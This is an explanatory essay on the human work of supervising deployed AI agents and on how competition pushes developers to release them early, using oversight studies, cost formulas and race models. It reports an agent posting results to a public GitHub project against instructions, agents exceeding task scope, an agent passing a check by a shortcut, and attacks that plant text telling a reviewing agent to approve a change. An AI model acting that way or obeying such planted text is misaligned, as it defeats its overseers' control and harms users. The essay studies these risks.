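# The human work of supervising deployed AI agents, and how competition affects when they are released

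## What supervising an AI agent involves

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a company's databases. Firms use agents to write software, handle office paperwork and answer customers. People still have to tell an agent what to do, approve some of its actions, read its output and correct its mistakes. If this takes longer than doing the job by hand, the agent saves no time. Buyers would like to know in advance how much supervision an agent needs, but developers compete with one another, and a developer in a hurry can release an agent before anyone has measured this.

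Researchers have no agreed definition of an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions such as running code or sending messages. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes such a system as working in a loop in which it plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs a person. For example, an agent given the receipts from an employee's business trip transcribes each one, picks out the amount and the vendor, and files the claim in the company's expense system. Without tools, the same model could read the receipts but not file the claim. If the expense system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may stop and ask whether to look up the expense policy.

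Passi and Singh argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that the user of an agent delegates both action and discretion, the judgement about which procedure to follow. The supervisor therefore has to check whether the result is right and whether the agent did anything unwanted along the way. Both checks matter more for a deployed agent, which does real work for customers or inside the firm that built it, than for one under test.

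### One code change, from briefing to final check

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions that Anthropic sampled from its customers' own applications in early 2026, so a code change is a reasonable example. GitHub, Microsoft's service for storing and sharing code, has a tutorial that follows a code change from start to finish with its agent, Copilot.

The programmer assigns Copilot an issue, which is a written request such as "add a guide for contributors", and can add a line of instruction, which might ask for a short file with a code of conduct. This is the **briefing**. One line is enough for a ten-minute demonstration, but real work takes more. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced programmers use agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each. The programmers refined their plans over several rounds,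 often with an AI's help, before letting the agent start. The 17 programmers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), most of them at Microsoft, could not always tell beforehand how much detail an agent needed, or when explaining the job would take more effort than doing it.

A running agent may reach a step that it isn't permitted to take alone. It then stops and asks a person to **approve** or refuse the step. On GitHub, this typically involves workflows, which are scripts that test or publish code and may have access to passwords and other secrets. By default, workflows don't run on the agent's changes until a person has inspected the changes and clicked a button, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. GitHub lets administrators turn off this requirement because waiting for approval holds up the work, according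 to its *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026).

**Monitoring** means watching the agent while it works. The programmer can open a log of the session, see which files Copilot reads and changes, and type a correction without stopping it. It is unclear how many people do this. The people Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in mid-2025 rarely watched at all, perhaps because they gave their agents small, quick jobs. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), and 57% said they watched the output and intervened when needed. Both findings are self-reported. In the survey, 65% of respondents had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or headed the wrong way, and 51% because it changed more than they had asked for. Only 34% cited a risky or destructive command. An action that goes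 beyond what the user or operator authorised is called a scope violation, and mild ones seem to be common.

When Copilot finishes, it opens a pull request, a proposed change that people can inspect before it joins the shared code. **Reviewing** it means reading the altered lines, running tests and trying out the feature. Some faults become visible only at this stage, because no plan captures everything the programmer wanted and the agent guesses the rest. **Correcting** comes next. Park and colleagues saw programmers either send the agent back with further instructions or fix the fault by hand when that was quicker. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that people felt they had to review the whole change again after each round of instructions, since the agent might have altered something else while fixing the first fault.

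For the final check, projects on GitHub can require a reviewer's approval. GitHub does not count the approval of the person who gave Copilot the task, so a second reviewer has to check the work. That reviewer no longer has to be human. *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a setting, off by default, that lets administrators count an approval from Copilot's automated reviewer towards the required number.

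If an error gets past every check, somebody has to notice the damage, trace it to the change and **clean up** after it, and this may be weeks later. The seven stages of supervision that Park and colleagues drew up do not include this last job, understandably, since they watched single sessions. The person who cleans up is often not the person who approved the change.

The supervision burden is the human time and attention that go into briefing, approving, monitoring, reviewing and correcting an agent, plus the harm from errors that supervisors miss. In *Human Oversight and Overload*, Garousi (2026) uses a narrower term, "oversight burden", for the effort of reviewing, validating, repairing and integrating what an AI produces. That term leaves out briefing, which is where some programmers do most of their thinking.

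### Before, during and after

A person can check an agent's work before it takes an action, while it runs, or after it finishes, and each kind of check misses things that another would catch.

Of these, only review before an action can prevent an irreversible mistake. In the simplest version, the agent asks for approval at every step. A task with dozens of steps then produces dozens of requests, and people start to approve them with little scrutiny, a habit known as approval fatigue. To address this, Anthropic lets users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve a whole plan at the start. Developers can also limit what the agent can reach. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, handles limits and approvals separately. A "sandbox" fixes what the agent is technically able to do, such as which folders it can write to, and an approval policy fixes when it must ask. The sandbox needs attention only once,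 when somebody sets it up. With automatic approval, the agent acts without asking a person, though software may check each action. Claude Code has a version called auto mode, in which a second AI model examines actions and blocks those it classes as dangerous. Anthropic warns users not to treat it as a replacement for review on sensitive operations.

Reviewing an agent's work after it finishes interrupts nobody, but the reviewer sees only what the work leaves behind. Wu and colleagues point out that a command can delete data, and a file read can expose a password, without leaving any trace in the finished code. Reading the code and approving the agent's actions are therefore separate checks, and a person may do one carefully and the other carelessly.

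An agent can also reach a correct result by luck. Passi and Singh report a case from a computational biology laboratory in which an agent had to compare the speed of fruit flies with a light on and with it off. The proper method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within tolerance and passed. Only reading the agent's steps exposed the shortcut, but reading them is slow. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents.

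By monitoring an agent as it works, a supervisor can stop a small mistake before it grows, without making the agent pause at every step. This is the most demanding way to supervise because the supervisor has to understand the agent's work while the agent is still adding to it.

### Counting the minutes

A simple sum shows whether the supervision is worth it:

**minutes saved = T − (b + r + p × c + q × L)**

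T is the time the task takes by hand. The bracketed terms make up the supervision burden. The time spent briefing the agent is b, and r is the time spent on review, including any approval requests and monitoring. The share of outputs that need correction is p, and c is the time to correct one, including checking it again. The share of outputs that go out with an uncaught error is q, so q = 0.02 means one output in fifty. L is the time later lost to each such error. Waiting for the agent does not count, on the assumption that the person does something useful meanwhile.

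The numbers below are invented. They describe a task that takes an hour by hand.

| Invented case (T = 60) | b | r | p × c | q × L | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick review, few corrections | 5 | 12 | 0.3 × 40 = 12 | 0 | 31 |
| Slow review, many corrections | 5 | 25 | 0.6 × 40 = 24 | 0 | 6 |
| The same, with some errors missed | 5 | 25 | 0.6 × 40 = 24 | 0.02 × 300 = 6 | 0 |

The agent in the second row gets four outputs in ten right the first time, but nearly all of the saving is gone. In the third row, one error in every fifty outputs is missed and takes five hours to undo, which eliminates the rest of the saving.

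Even with a perfect agent (p and q set to zero in the second row), the saving is only 30 minutes, because the person still has to brief the agent and review its work. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) derives the general result that the time a person spends specifying, waiting and checking limits how much faster any AI can make the work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks, uses similar accounting, in which an expert tries the model, reviews the output and does the job personally if the output is not good enough. Lijo calculates that review alone took over a quarter of the time needed to do the job by hand, so instant and flawless output would have made that workflow at most 3.7 times faster.

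Reviewing less to get around the ceiling can let errors through, because r and q are connected. Lijo imagines two analysts who each get an AI draft of a brief that takes 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks the figures against the sources, corrects two and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six, but passes the two wrong figures to whoever relies on the brief. Measuring only the time until the work is handed over makes people who don't check it look more productive.

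Averages also hide rare disasters. An error that occurs in one output out of 10,000 and takes up 1,000 hours adds an average of six minutes per task, the same as the missed errors in the table. A firm could run the agent on several hundred tasks without seeing such an error.

### Stages of release, and who finds out

A developer usually brings an agent to market in stages. The first is internal use, when its own staff work with the agent. OpenAI, for instance, runs Codex internally, where it automates routine approvals and limits which network addresses the agent can reach. Developers can also collect data at this stage. Anthropic found that the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session among its staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. The second stage is a limited preview, in which some customers try the agent or feature while the developer still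 calls it unfinished. The third is general availability, when anyone who pays can use it as a regular product.

Auto mode went through the later stages quickly. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) records a research preview on 24 March, at first for customers on one business plan, and general availability on 10 July. By November, most new interactive sessions began in auto mode. A "preview" label means that a product is unfinished, but it is not a reliable guide to how many people use it. GitHub kept its Copilot coding agent in "public preview" in 2025, under special licence terms and with a notice that it might change.

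Release timing matters because if the developer has not measured an agent's reliability, its users have to do so by checking its work. Reliability here means how often the agent completes a given kind of task correctly and within its authorisation, and nobody can tell that by inspecting the product. Lijo calculates how much checking is needed for an imagined task in which a defect takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and ten hours to deal with if it escapes. Skipping review makes sense for that task only if fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are defective. To be 95% confident of that, somebody has to check 352 drafts and find no defects. At 12 minutes per review, the figure in the table's first row, this takes 70 hours.

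Users who guess an agent's error rate can guess badly. Lijo also ran an experiment in which an AI model reviewed financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true rate, the model caught every error. When they put the rate at 3%, it checked far less, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with errors. The model was following the costs in its instructions, so the figures do not carry over to people, but a person who trusts a new agent too much has the same reason to skip the check.

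A careful user learns p within days, because every correction is visible, but nobody learns q until the missed errors start to surface, and by then the agent may have done months of work. With longer internal use before release, the developer could do some of this learning once instead of leaving each customer to repeat it. The developer could not do all of it, because p and q depend on the customer's own code, rules and habits, which the developer's staff do not work with.

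## The case for releasing agents early and supervising them less over time

OpenAI argues that real use exposes faults that a developer's tests miss. It therefore releases systems in stages and corrects them as it learns, a policy it calls iterative deployment. Other arguments for early release or lighter supervision are that agents can handle more autonomy than people grant them, that human review of their work achieves little, and that customers will punish a firm whose agents aren't ready.

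### Learning from use

An early version of the argument appears in OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). By then the company had spent almost two years giving outside developers access to GPT-3, a model that wrote text. It had worried most about political disinformation, but the hundreds of users it stopped from misusing the model had a much wider range of purposes, from spam for dubious medical products to racist role-play. The company had also limited how much text the model could produce, because past influence campaigns had relied on people writing long texts. A pilot study then found that such limits had little effect on how often users broke the rules.

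OpenAI was using the phrase "iterative deployment" by November 2022, when it launched ChatGPT. In a 2023 statement on artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI systems generally smarter than humans, OpenAI said that early releases let people learn "while the stakes are relatively low". If developers release weaker systems first, people don't have only one chance to get a very powerful system right.

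This reasoning assumes that AI improves gradually. According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, the company used to expect one sudden jump to world-changing AI. On that view, developers can learn little about later systems from today's and can only practise being careful. OpenAI did this in 2019, when it initially withheld GPT-2, an earlier text generator. If each system is only somewhat more capable than the last, people who use the current one will find faults that the next might share. OpenAI therefore concluded that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

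The fullest recent statement of this case, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that the company's tests had not captured. In one case, staff had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's chat service, but it also posted them to a public GitHub project. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions better during long sessions, and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions. When staff replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access. OpenAI concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate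 every behavior". Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) keeps the staged approach, with sandboxes during research, close monitoring during internal use and further safeguards at public release.

Iterative deployment works only if somebody notices the faults, reports them and fixes them. OpenAI credits its success in the July case to limited, monitored access. A customer who runs an agent without watching it may not notice any faults, and the record of incidents is the place to check whether developers fix the ones customers do report.

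Early failures must also be reversible, which can be hard even in a small trial. In the Slack case, the company quickly closed the public GitHub posting, which described a faster way to train a small language model. But other people in the same public contest had already seen it, and several later record entries cited it, including one by an Anthropic model. The leak did no obvious harm, but closing the page would have been just as ineffective if the agent had posted a password or a medical record.

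The stakes have also risen since 2023. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, rates Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first time the company has given a model that rating. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said in 2023 that it would change its plans if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted, and it has since accepted some limits. In November 2025 it wrote that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to control them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues, which would put a check well before release.

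Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, is the first author listed on the 2022 post describing the policy, but he has criticised the 2025 version. Fortune (2025) reported his objection that it nudges the company towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Such evidence is hard to get before release, particularly if one believes that only release can provide it.

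The most direct objection is that a developer can learn much of this without releasing anything, and the best evidence for it comes from OpenAI itself. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations with an older model, replaces that model's answers with ones from the unreleased model, and checks the new answers for unwanted behaviour. Across about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of behaviour, the median predicted rate was off by a factor of 1.5, so a fault that occurred ten times in 100,000 answers might have been predicted to occur 15 times. For coding agents, the company replayed 120,000 of its employees' sessions. A second AI model simulated the responses from files, commands and websites, so the agent could not act on anything real.

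Replay only partly replaces release. It cannot measure faults that occur less often than about once in 200,000 messages, and people may use a more capable model in ways they never used the old one. It also needs a record of real use, though not necessarily the developer's own. Predictions based on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that outsiders can use, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on the company's recent data. Replay therefore weakens the case for using customers to find common faults, but not rare ones. Wide use will eventually reveal a fault that occurs once in ten million conversations, but only by exposing a customer to it.

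### Autonomy that users don't grant

Anthropic argues that people could already supervise agents less than they do. In a February 2026 study, it described a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. Much of its evidence comes from the length of turns in Claude Code, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. Because the rise was steady, with no jumps when new models came out, Anthropic inferred that it was only partly due to better models, and that users were also learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work.

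Two further observations support the same conclusion. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled over the same months in which people intervened less. METR, which measures AI capabilities, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours, but the longest turns in practice lasted only about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that these two figures aren't directly comparable, because METR's is the time a person would take and the other is the time the agent ran.

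Anthropic therefore advised lawmakers against requiring people to approve every action, which it wrote "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It preferred rules that focus on whether a person is in a position to monitor the agent and step in. It found that experienced users approve fewer actions but interrupt the agent more often. The agent can also share some of the work by stopping to ask questions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic concedes that it may not be asking at the right moments. The company later acted on this view, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced automatic approval as the standard setting on several plans.

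The argument depends on why users hold back. They are wasting time if they do so out of habit, or because the product's settings made them approve everything. But if an agent fails half of all five-hour tasks, they may be right to keep it on shorter ones. The staff figures are weak evidence against this, because Claude classified which sessions had succeeded and Anthropic's employees are not typical customers. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling. Anthropic suggests that new users and more tightly defined work tasks may explain the drop.

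Anthropic itself raises the most direct objection in its footnotes. Software is unusually easy to supervise because people can run code and see whether it works. In law, medicine or finance, checking a result may take as much expertise as producing it. A lawyer who stops approving each step may have no easy way to tell when to intervene.

Stepping in also comes too late for some actions. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions in its sample were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This is a good reason to keep requiring approval for those actions, but a poor one for requiring it for the rest. Anthropic's case against blanket approval rules is strong, at least where software can distinguish irreversible actions from reversible ones. Its claim that agents in general deserve more autonomy has much weaker support.

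### Doing without human reviewers

A user who doesn't approve an agent's steps along the way can still read the finished work. In *The End of Code Review* (2026), Martin Monperrus, a researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, argues that for most software changes nobody should have to read the finished code. He bases his argument on earlier studies and presents no new experiment.

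Monperrus starts from the purposes of code review, which are to find defects, enforce a common style, spread knowledge among colleagues and keep the team aware of how the code is changing. He first claims that agents can serve all of these purposes at lower cost. He cites Microsoft research finding that human reviewers seldom catch deep logic errors and mostly comment on style and small improvements. A person usually reads only the changed lines, while an agent can read the whole file, the tests and each function's history, then fix what it finds and rerun the tests. As evidence of agents' ability, he points to SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects. An early system solved about 1.7% of them, and the best agents now solve more than 80%. An agent can also spread knowledge by writing an explanation of each change when it is merged.

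Most firms start by having an agent write the code and requiring a person to review it. Monperrus's second claim is that this arrangement is a dead end, partly because the review provides no real assurance. An agent can produce hundreds of lines that look right but contain subtle errors, and the reviewer approves them because the tests pass and close reading is exhausting.

The other problem is volume. Agents produce more code while the number of reviewers stays the same, which is why Monperrus says that mandatory human review becomes the next bottleneck. If a team can review 20 changes a day and agents raise its output from 20 to 30, the backlog grows by ten changes a day and reaches 200 after 20 working days. The team can slow the agents down, which gives up the benefit of having them, or it can hurry the reviews.

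Third, Monperrus argues that as agents improve, human review eventually costs more than it is worth, and he believes routine changes have already reached that point. Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review, and a change often waits more than a day for comments. Better agents leave fewer defects that only a person would catch, but the person's time costs as much as before.

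He would have a second, independent agent review the first one's work. People would step in when the reviewing agent reports uncertainty or when a change exceeds a set level of risk. They would also continue to review new architecture and regulated code, where the law may require a named person to take responsibility. GitHub has taken a step in this direction with an optional setting that counts Copilot's approval towards the required number of approvals.

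Monperrus answers five objections, with varying success:

- **Silent mistakes.** An agent may approve a defective change without any sign of doubt. He suggests requiring several different agents to agree, and training them to say when they don't know.
- **Shared blind spots.** If related models write and review the code, both may miss the same flaw. He would give security checks to specialised models.
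- **Hidden instructions.** An attacker can plant text in a change that tells the reviewing agent to approve it. He concedes that nobody has a complete defence, and that human reviewers don't have this weakness.
- **Architecture.** Judging whether a change suits the long-term design takes a person. He replies that this belongs in design documents and separate reviews, since line-by-line reviewers rarely do it anyway.
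- **Ethics and accountability.** A person should answer for harm to users. He would settle such matters when a team sets its requirements, and watch for problems after release.

The plan works only if reviewing agents catch most of what people would have caught. The most direct threat to that is shared blind spots, because two agents that make the same mistakes amount to one check. SWE-bench doesn't settle whether agents can review well, because it measures whether they can repair a known problem well enough to pass existing tests. A reviewer has to find problems that nobody has reported and that the tests may not cover. Evidence that human review is weak doesn't show that agents would do it well. The paper also lists keeping the team aware of changes as a purpose at the start, but makes no separate argument about it.

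Monperrus doesn't quantify the point at which human review stops being worthwhile, but the earlier calculation gives a rough idea. Dropping the 25-minute review in the invented slow cases saves time as long as the team loses less than 25 minutes per output, on average, to the extra errors that escape. If the team loses five hours to each escaped error, it breaks even at one extra error in every 12 outputs, and most reviewing agents could probably stay below that rate. If it loses 1,000 hours to each, it breaks even at one in 2,400. Monperrus's exception for high-risk changes is therefore essential, and it requires somebody to know in advance which changes are high-risk.

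His proposal also conflicts with iterative deployment, which relies on people noticing faults. A team that no longer reads its agents' code will notice fewer faults and have less to report to the developer.

### Whether buyers punish unreliable agents

If customers abandon agents that make too many mistakes, a firm that releases too soon loses customers, so no regulator has to tell it to wait. OpenAI offered some support for this in 2022. Its InstructGPT models, trained to follow users' intentions, came from safety research with no commercial aim, yet developers overwhelmingly preferred them to the original GPT-3. The new models stayed on task, produced fewer harmful or incorrect answers, and needed fewer worked examples in their instructions, so people spent less time briefing them.

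The same should apply to agents, because buyers have to supervise the agents they use. A buyer who tries two agents, one needing much less correction than the other, will soon notice which saves more time. Developers seem to expect buyers to care about such differences. For example, Anthropic promoted its automatic mode partly with an outside test in which Claude Code resisted more attacks than OpenAI's Codex.

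For this pressure to work, buyers have to see the faults, bear the losses they cause and be able to leave. The developer may collect months of fees before missed errors surface. A company that has built its instructions and checks around one agent will also find it expensive to switch. The pressure is also in tension with iterative deployment, which relies on customers staying long enough to report what went wrong. A customer who leaves deprives the developer of revenue but may teach it very little.

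OpenAI named two exceptions in 2022. The first is that some harms fall on people who aren't customers. Automated copywriting, for example, can help the person who sells the text while filling the internet with poor information. An agent that sends unwanted messages to strangers creates the same problem, since the strangers have no subscription to cancel. The second exception is an objection to the whole argument. More powerful systems often take longer to evaluate and make safe, and the delay reduces the developer's immediate profit. The firm has to weigh that certain loss against customers it might lose later.

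A developer has more to lose by waiting when a rival offers a similar product. Huamani (2026) reported in *OpenAI CEO announces new AI agent and avoids mention of security concerns* that OpenAI introduced its Dots agents within a week of Meta's competing agent, Muse, surging in popularity, and one day after announcing that it was holding back a new model because of its researchers' security concerns. The firm was evidently willing to delay one product while it launched another. Buyers can reward a developer for delaying an agent only if a more reliable one is on sale. If every developer releases at the same early stage, a dissatisfied customer can only switch to another agent that nobody has tested for long.

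## The case that competition brings agents to market too soon

If a developer tests an agent for another month, its rivals may sign up customers who would otherwise have waited, and some of those customers will be hard to win back. If it releases the agent now, many of the people who have to deal with the agent's mistakes will work for somebody else. The argument against early release is that these two facts lead firms to stop testing too soon, even if everyone is honest and careful.

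### When it pays to stop testing

Suppose an agent already works, and its developer must choose between releasing it now and testing it for one more month. Let D be what the delay costs the developer, including lost sales, lost customers and anything it would have learned from real use. Let H be the harm that the month of testing would prevent, on average, counting harm to everybody. The developer pays for only a fraction of that harm, f, through refunds, lawsuits and cancelled subscriptions. Waiting therefore saves the developer f × H and costs it D, so a developer that cares only about profit releases when

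**D > f × H**

H can be large even if there is no disaster. If testing spared customers two minutes of checking on each of 30 million tasks, they would save a million hours, worth $100m at $100 an hour.

In the invented case below, the month of testing prevents $100m of harm. A developer that bears 30% of that harm avoids $30m in losses by waiting. It waits if the delay costs $20m. If a rival's product raises that cost to $60m, it releases the agent immediately, even though the agent is no more reliable. A developer that bears 70% of the harm avoids $70m in losses, so it waits in both cases.

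| Developer's share of harm | Value of waiting | If delay costs $20m | If delay costs $60m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $30m | Waits | Releases |
| 70% | $70m | Waits | Waits |

Testing usually finds less as it goes on. Suppose each further month of testing prevents half as much harm as the one before, and delay costs $20m a month. The developer that bears 30% of the harm then tests for one month, and the one that bears 70% tests for two. If delay costs $60m a month instead, the first developer doesn't test at all and the second tests for one month. Even a developer that bore all the harm would cut its testing from three months to one.

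A release comes too soon only if another month of testing would have prevented more harm than the delay would have cost customers and firms combined. Customers would lose a month's use of the agent, which could be worth more than $100m to them. The developer would lose $60m, but much of that may be sales that go to the rival, which is not a loss to the two firms combined.

The developer can also point out that waiting may prevent less harm than it seems to. If half of its customers spend the month using a rival's equally untested agent, roughly half of the harm happens anyway. This is a reasonable argument for one firm acting alone, but every firm can make it.

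A firm with no rivals can also release an agent too soon. A monopolist that bears 30% of the harm still releases early if a month's sales are worth $40m to it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models AI development and divides the incentive to race into impatience for profit, disregard for the risk to others, and the contest between firms, of which only the contest would disappear without rivals.

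### What a month's delay costs

The delay costs above are invented, but there is some evidence on how quickly a developer loses business when it doesn't release new models. Zhang, Zhang and Xu, in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), tracked weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software firms buy access to models from nearly every major developer. A leading model's share of revenue halved within 12 weeks of its launch period, and newer models from rivals took about four-fifths of what it lost.

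They also estimated how quickly a developer would lose market share if it stopped releasing new models. At that rate, it would lose about 16% of its share in the first month and 87% within a year. The pressure varied widely by type of work. In programming, where agents are most common, a leading model lost half its share in nine weeks. In role-play this took seven months, and in translation there was no measurable decline.

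These figures probably overstate the pressure on a typical agent developer. OpenRouter's customers can switch models by changing one line of text, while a large company with a negotiated contract and its own checks built around one agent switches more slowly. A falling share also doesn't necessarily mean falling revenue. The marketplace grew about twelvefold during a typical leading model's first year, so the revenue of models still on sale at the end of that year was roughly unchanged. Still, a firm that sells coding agents to customers who can leave easily has good reason to think that delaying a release by a month matters.

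### Who pays when an agent fails

How much of the harm the developer pays for depends on who suffers it and whether they can trace it. Customers bear much of the supervision burden through their employees' time, while other harms affect people who never chose to use the agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a purchasing agent that misreads a supplier's web page and places a bad order. This changes the supplier's sales and a competitor's revenue, and it could endanger workers if the item matters for safety. A clerk who misread the page would place one bad order, but the agent keeps ordering until somebody corrects the page or stops it, and in this example it places 40 orders before anyone looks.

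Economists call a harm to people outside a transaction an externality. The usual remedy is to make whoever caused the harm pay for it, but here the supplier's page, the model, the firm that let the agent place orders and the infrequent checks all contributed. Without a record of what the agent read and did, nobody can divide the cost among those responsible. The victims can also be other firms. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) gives the example of the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

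Catalini, Hui and Wu, in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), apply similar reasoning to firms that use agents. In their model, a firm chooses how much to spend on checking its agents' work. It weighs that expense against the share of the harm from unchecked work that it will bear itself, through the courts, insurance premiums or damage to its reputation. As that share approaches zero, the firm spends as little on checking as it can. The same firm spends more on checking when it runs more agents, because it has more to lose.

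A developer can therefore leave burdens with its customers, who can pass some on to outsiders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread out, delayed or hard to trace. It adds that firms risk losing customers to less cautious competitors if they delay a release for more testing. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence on how well these work in the long term.

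### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early mathematical version of the argument. It is about the race to build the first very powerful AI rather than office software, so its model has a single prize and a single possible disaster.

In the model, n teams compete to finish first. Each has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's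 success as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more the race depends on differences in capability rather than in safety level.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, even their own:

1. A team that lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ.
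2. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/μ.
3. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now less safe. This costs it ε/n.
4. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, which gives s = μ/(e × n). If μ is at least e × n, every team chooses complete safety.

Below that limit, doubling the number of teams halves the safety level. Each team gives up a little safety for a better chance of winning, so this can happen even if no team is reckless.

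The result changes when every team knows every team's capability. The strongest team wins, and it takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. Suppose it leads the runner-up by Δ and chooses safety level s. The runner-up could overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, and would then succeed with about that probability. If the runner-up lets the leader win, it gets s × (1 − e) on average. These payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader can choose no higher safety level than Δ/e. With e = 1, a leader who is ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80% risk of disaster, while one who is ahead by 1 or more takes every precaution.

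The formulas for the three cases give the following risks of disaster when μ = 2 and e = 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams and more information both tend to raise the risk, with two exceptions. When teams know only their own capability, only the weak ones take chances, so if skill matters a lot, adding teams lowers the risk by making a weak team less likely to win. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers it from 3% to about 1.3%. When both μ and e are low, it can also be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

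The market for agents differs from this race. A firm that releases second can still sell its product, and most agent errors harm a few people rather than everyone. Teams in the race also choose their safety level only once, get no customer complaints, and can't fix anything afterward. The percentages therefore can't be predictions about agents. The reasoning in the numbered steps still applies, because a firm that expects to win customers by releasing first has a reason to accept more risk, and a closer rival strengthens that reason.

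Later work supports parts of this argument. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed. If the market is large enough, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested people in a similar game. Participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Unlike firms, they had no lawyers or reputation to consider, so the experiment is only modest evidence about how firms behave.

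### Selling first and fixing later

Agents are software, and software firms can repair a product after they have sold it. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a firm that chooses when to release a program and how much to invest in patching, which means fixing faults after release. In the model, a firm that invests more in patching can enter the market earlier. Providing a patch costs about the same for a thousand customers as for a million, because an extra copy costs almost nothing.

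Suppose that a fault costs $800,000 more to fix after release than before, and that each customer brings in $10 a month. With 10,000 customers, releasing a month early earns $100,000, so the firm fixes the fault first. With a million customers, it earns $10m, so the firm releases the program and patches it later. The two choices break even at 80,000 customers. Selling more cars doesn't give a car maker the same reason to release early if it has to replace a faulty part at $200 a car, because the cost of the recall grows with sales. The 2006 version of *Sell First, Fix Later* draws the same contrast between software, which a firm has a reason to release with more bugs in a larger market, and physical goods, whose quality doesn't depend on market size.

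The 2003 paper also models a market shared by two firms, in which the one that offers customers greater value always enters earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but customers can use it sooner and get better support afterwards.

This only partly supports the case against early release, because the same model implies that a monopolist releases its software later than would be best for society. Some competition could therefore bring the release closer to the best date. A likely reason for the monopolist's delay is that customers keep part of the benefit of having a product sooner, so the monopolist gives that benefit too little weight. The argument for competition is weaker when a product can harm people who don't buy it, because they bear some of the harm from its bugs without benefiting from it.

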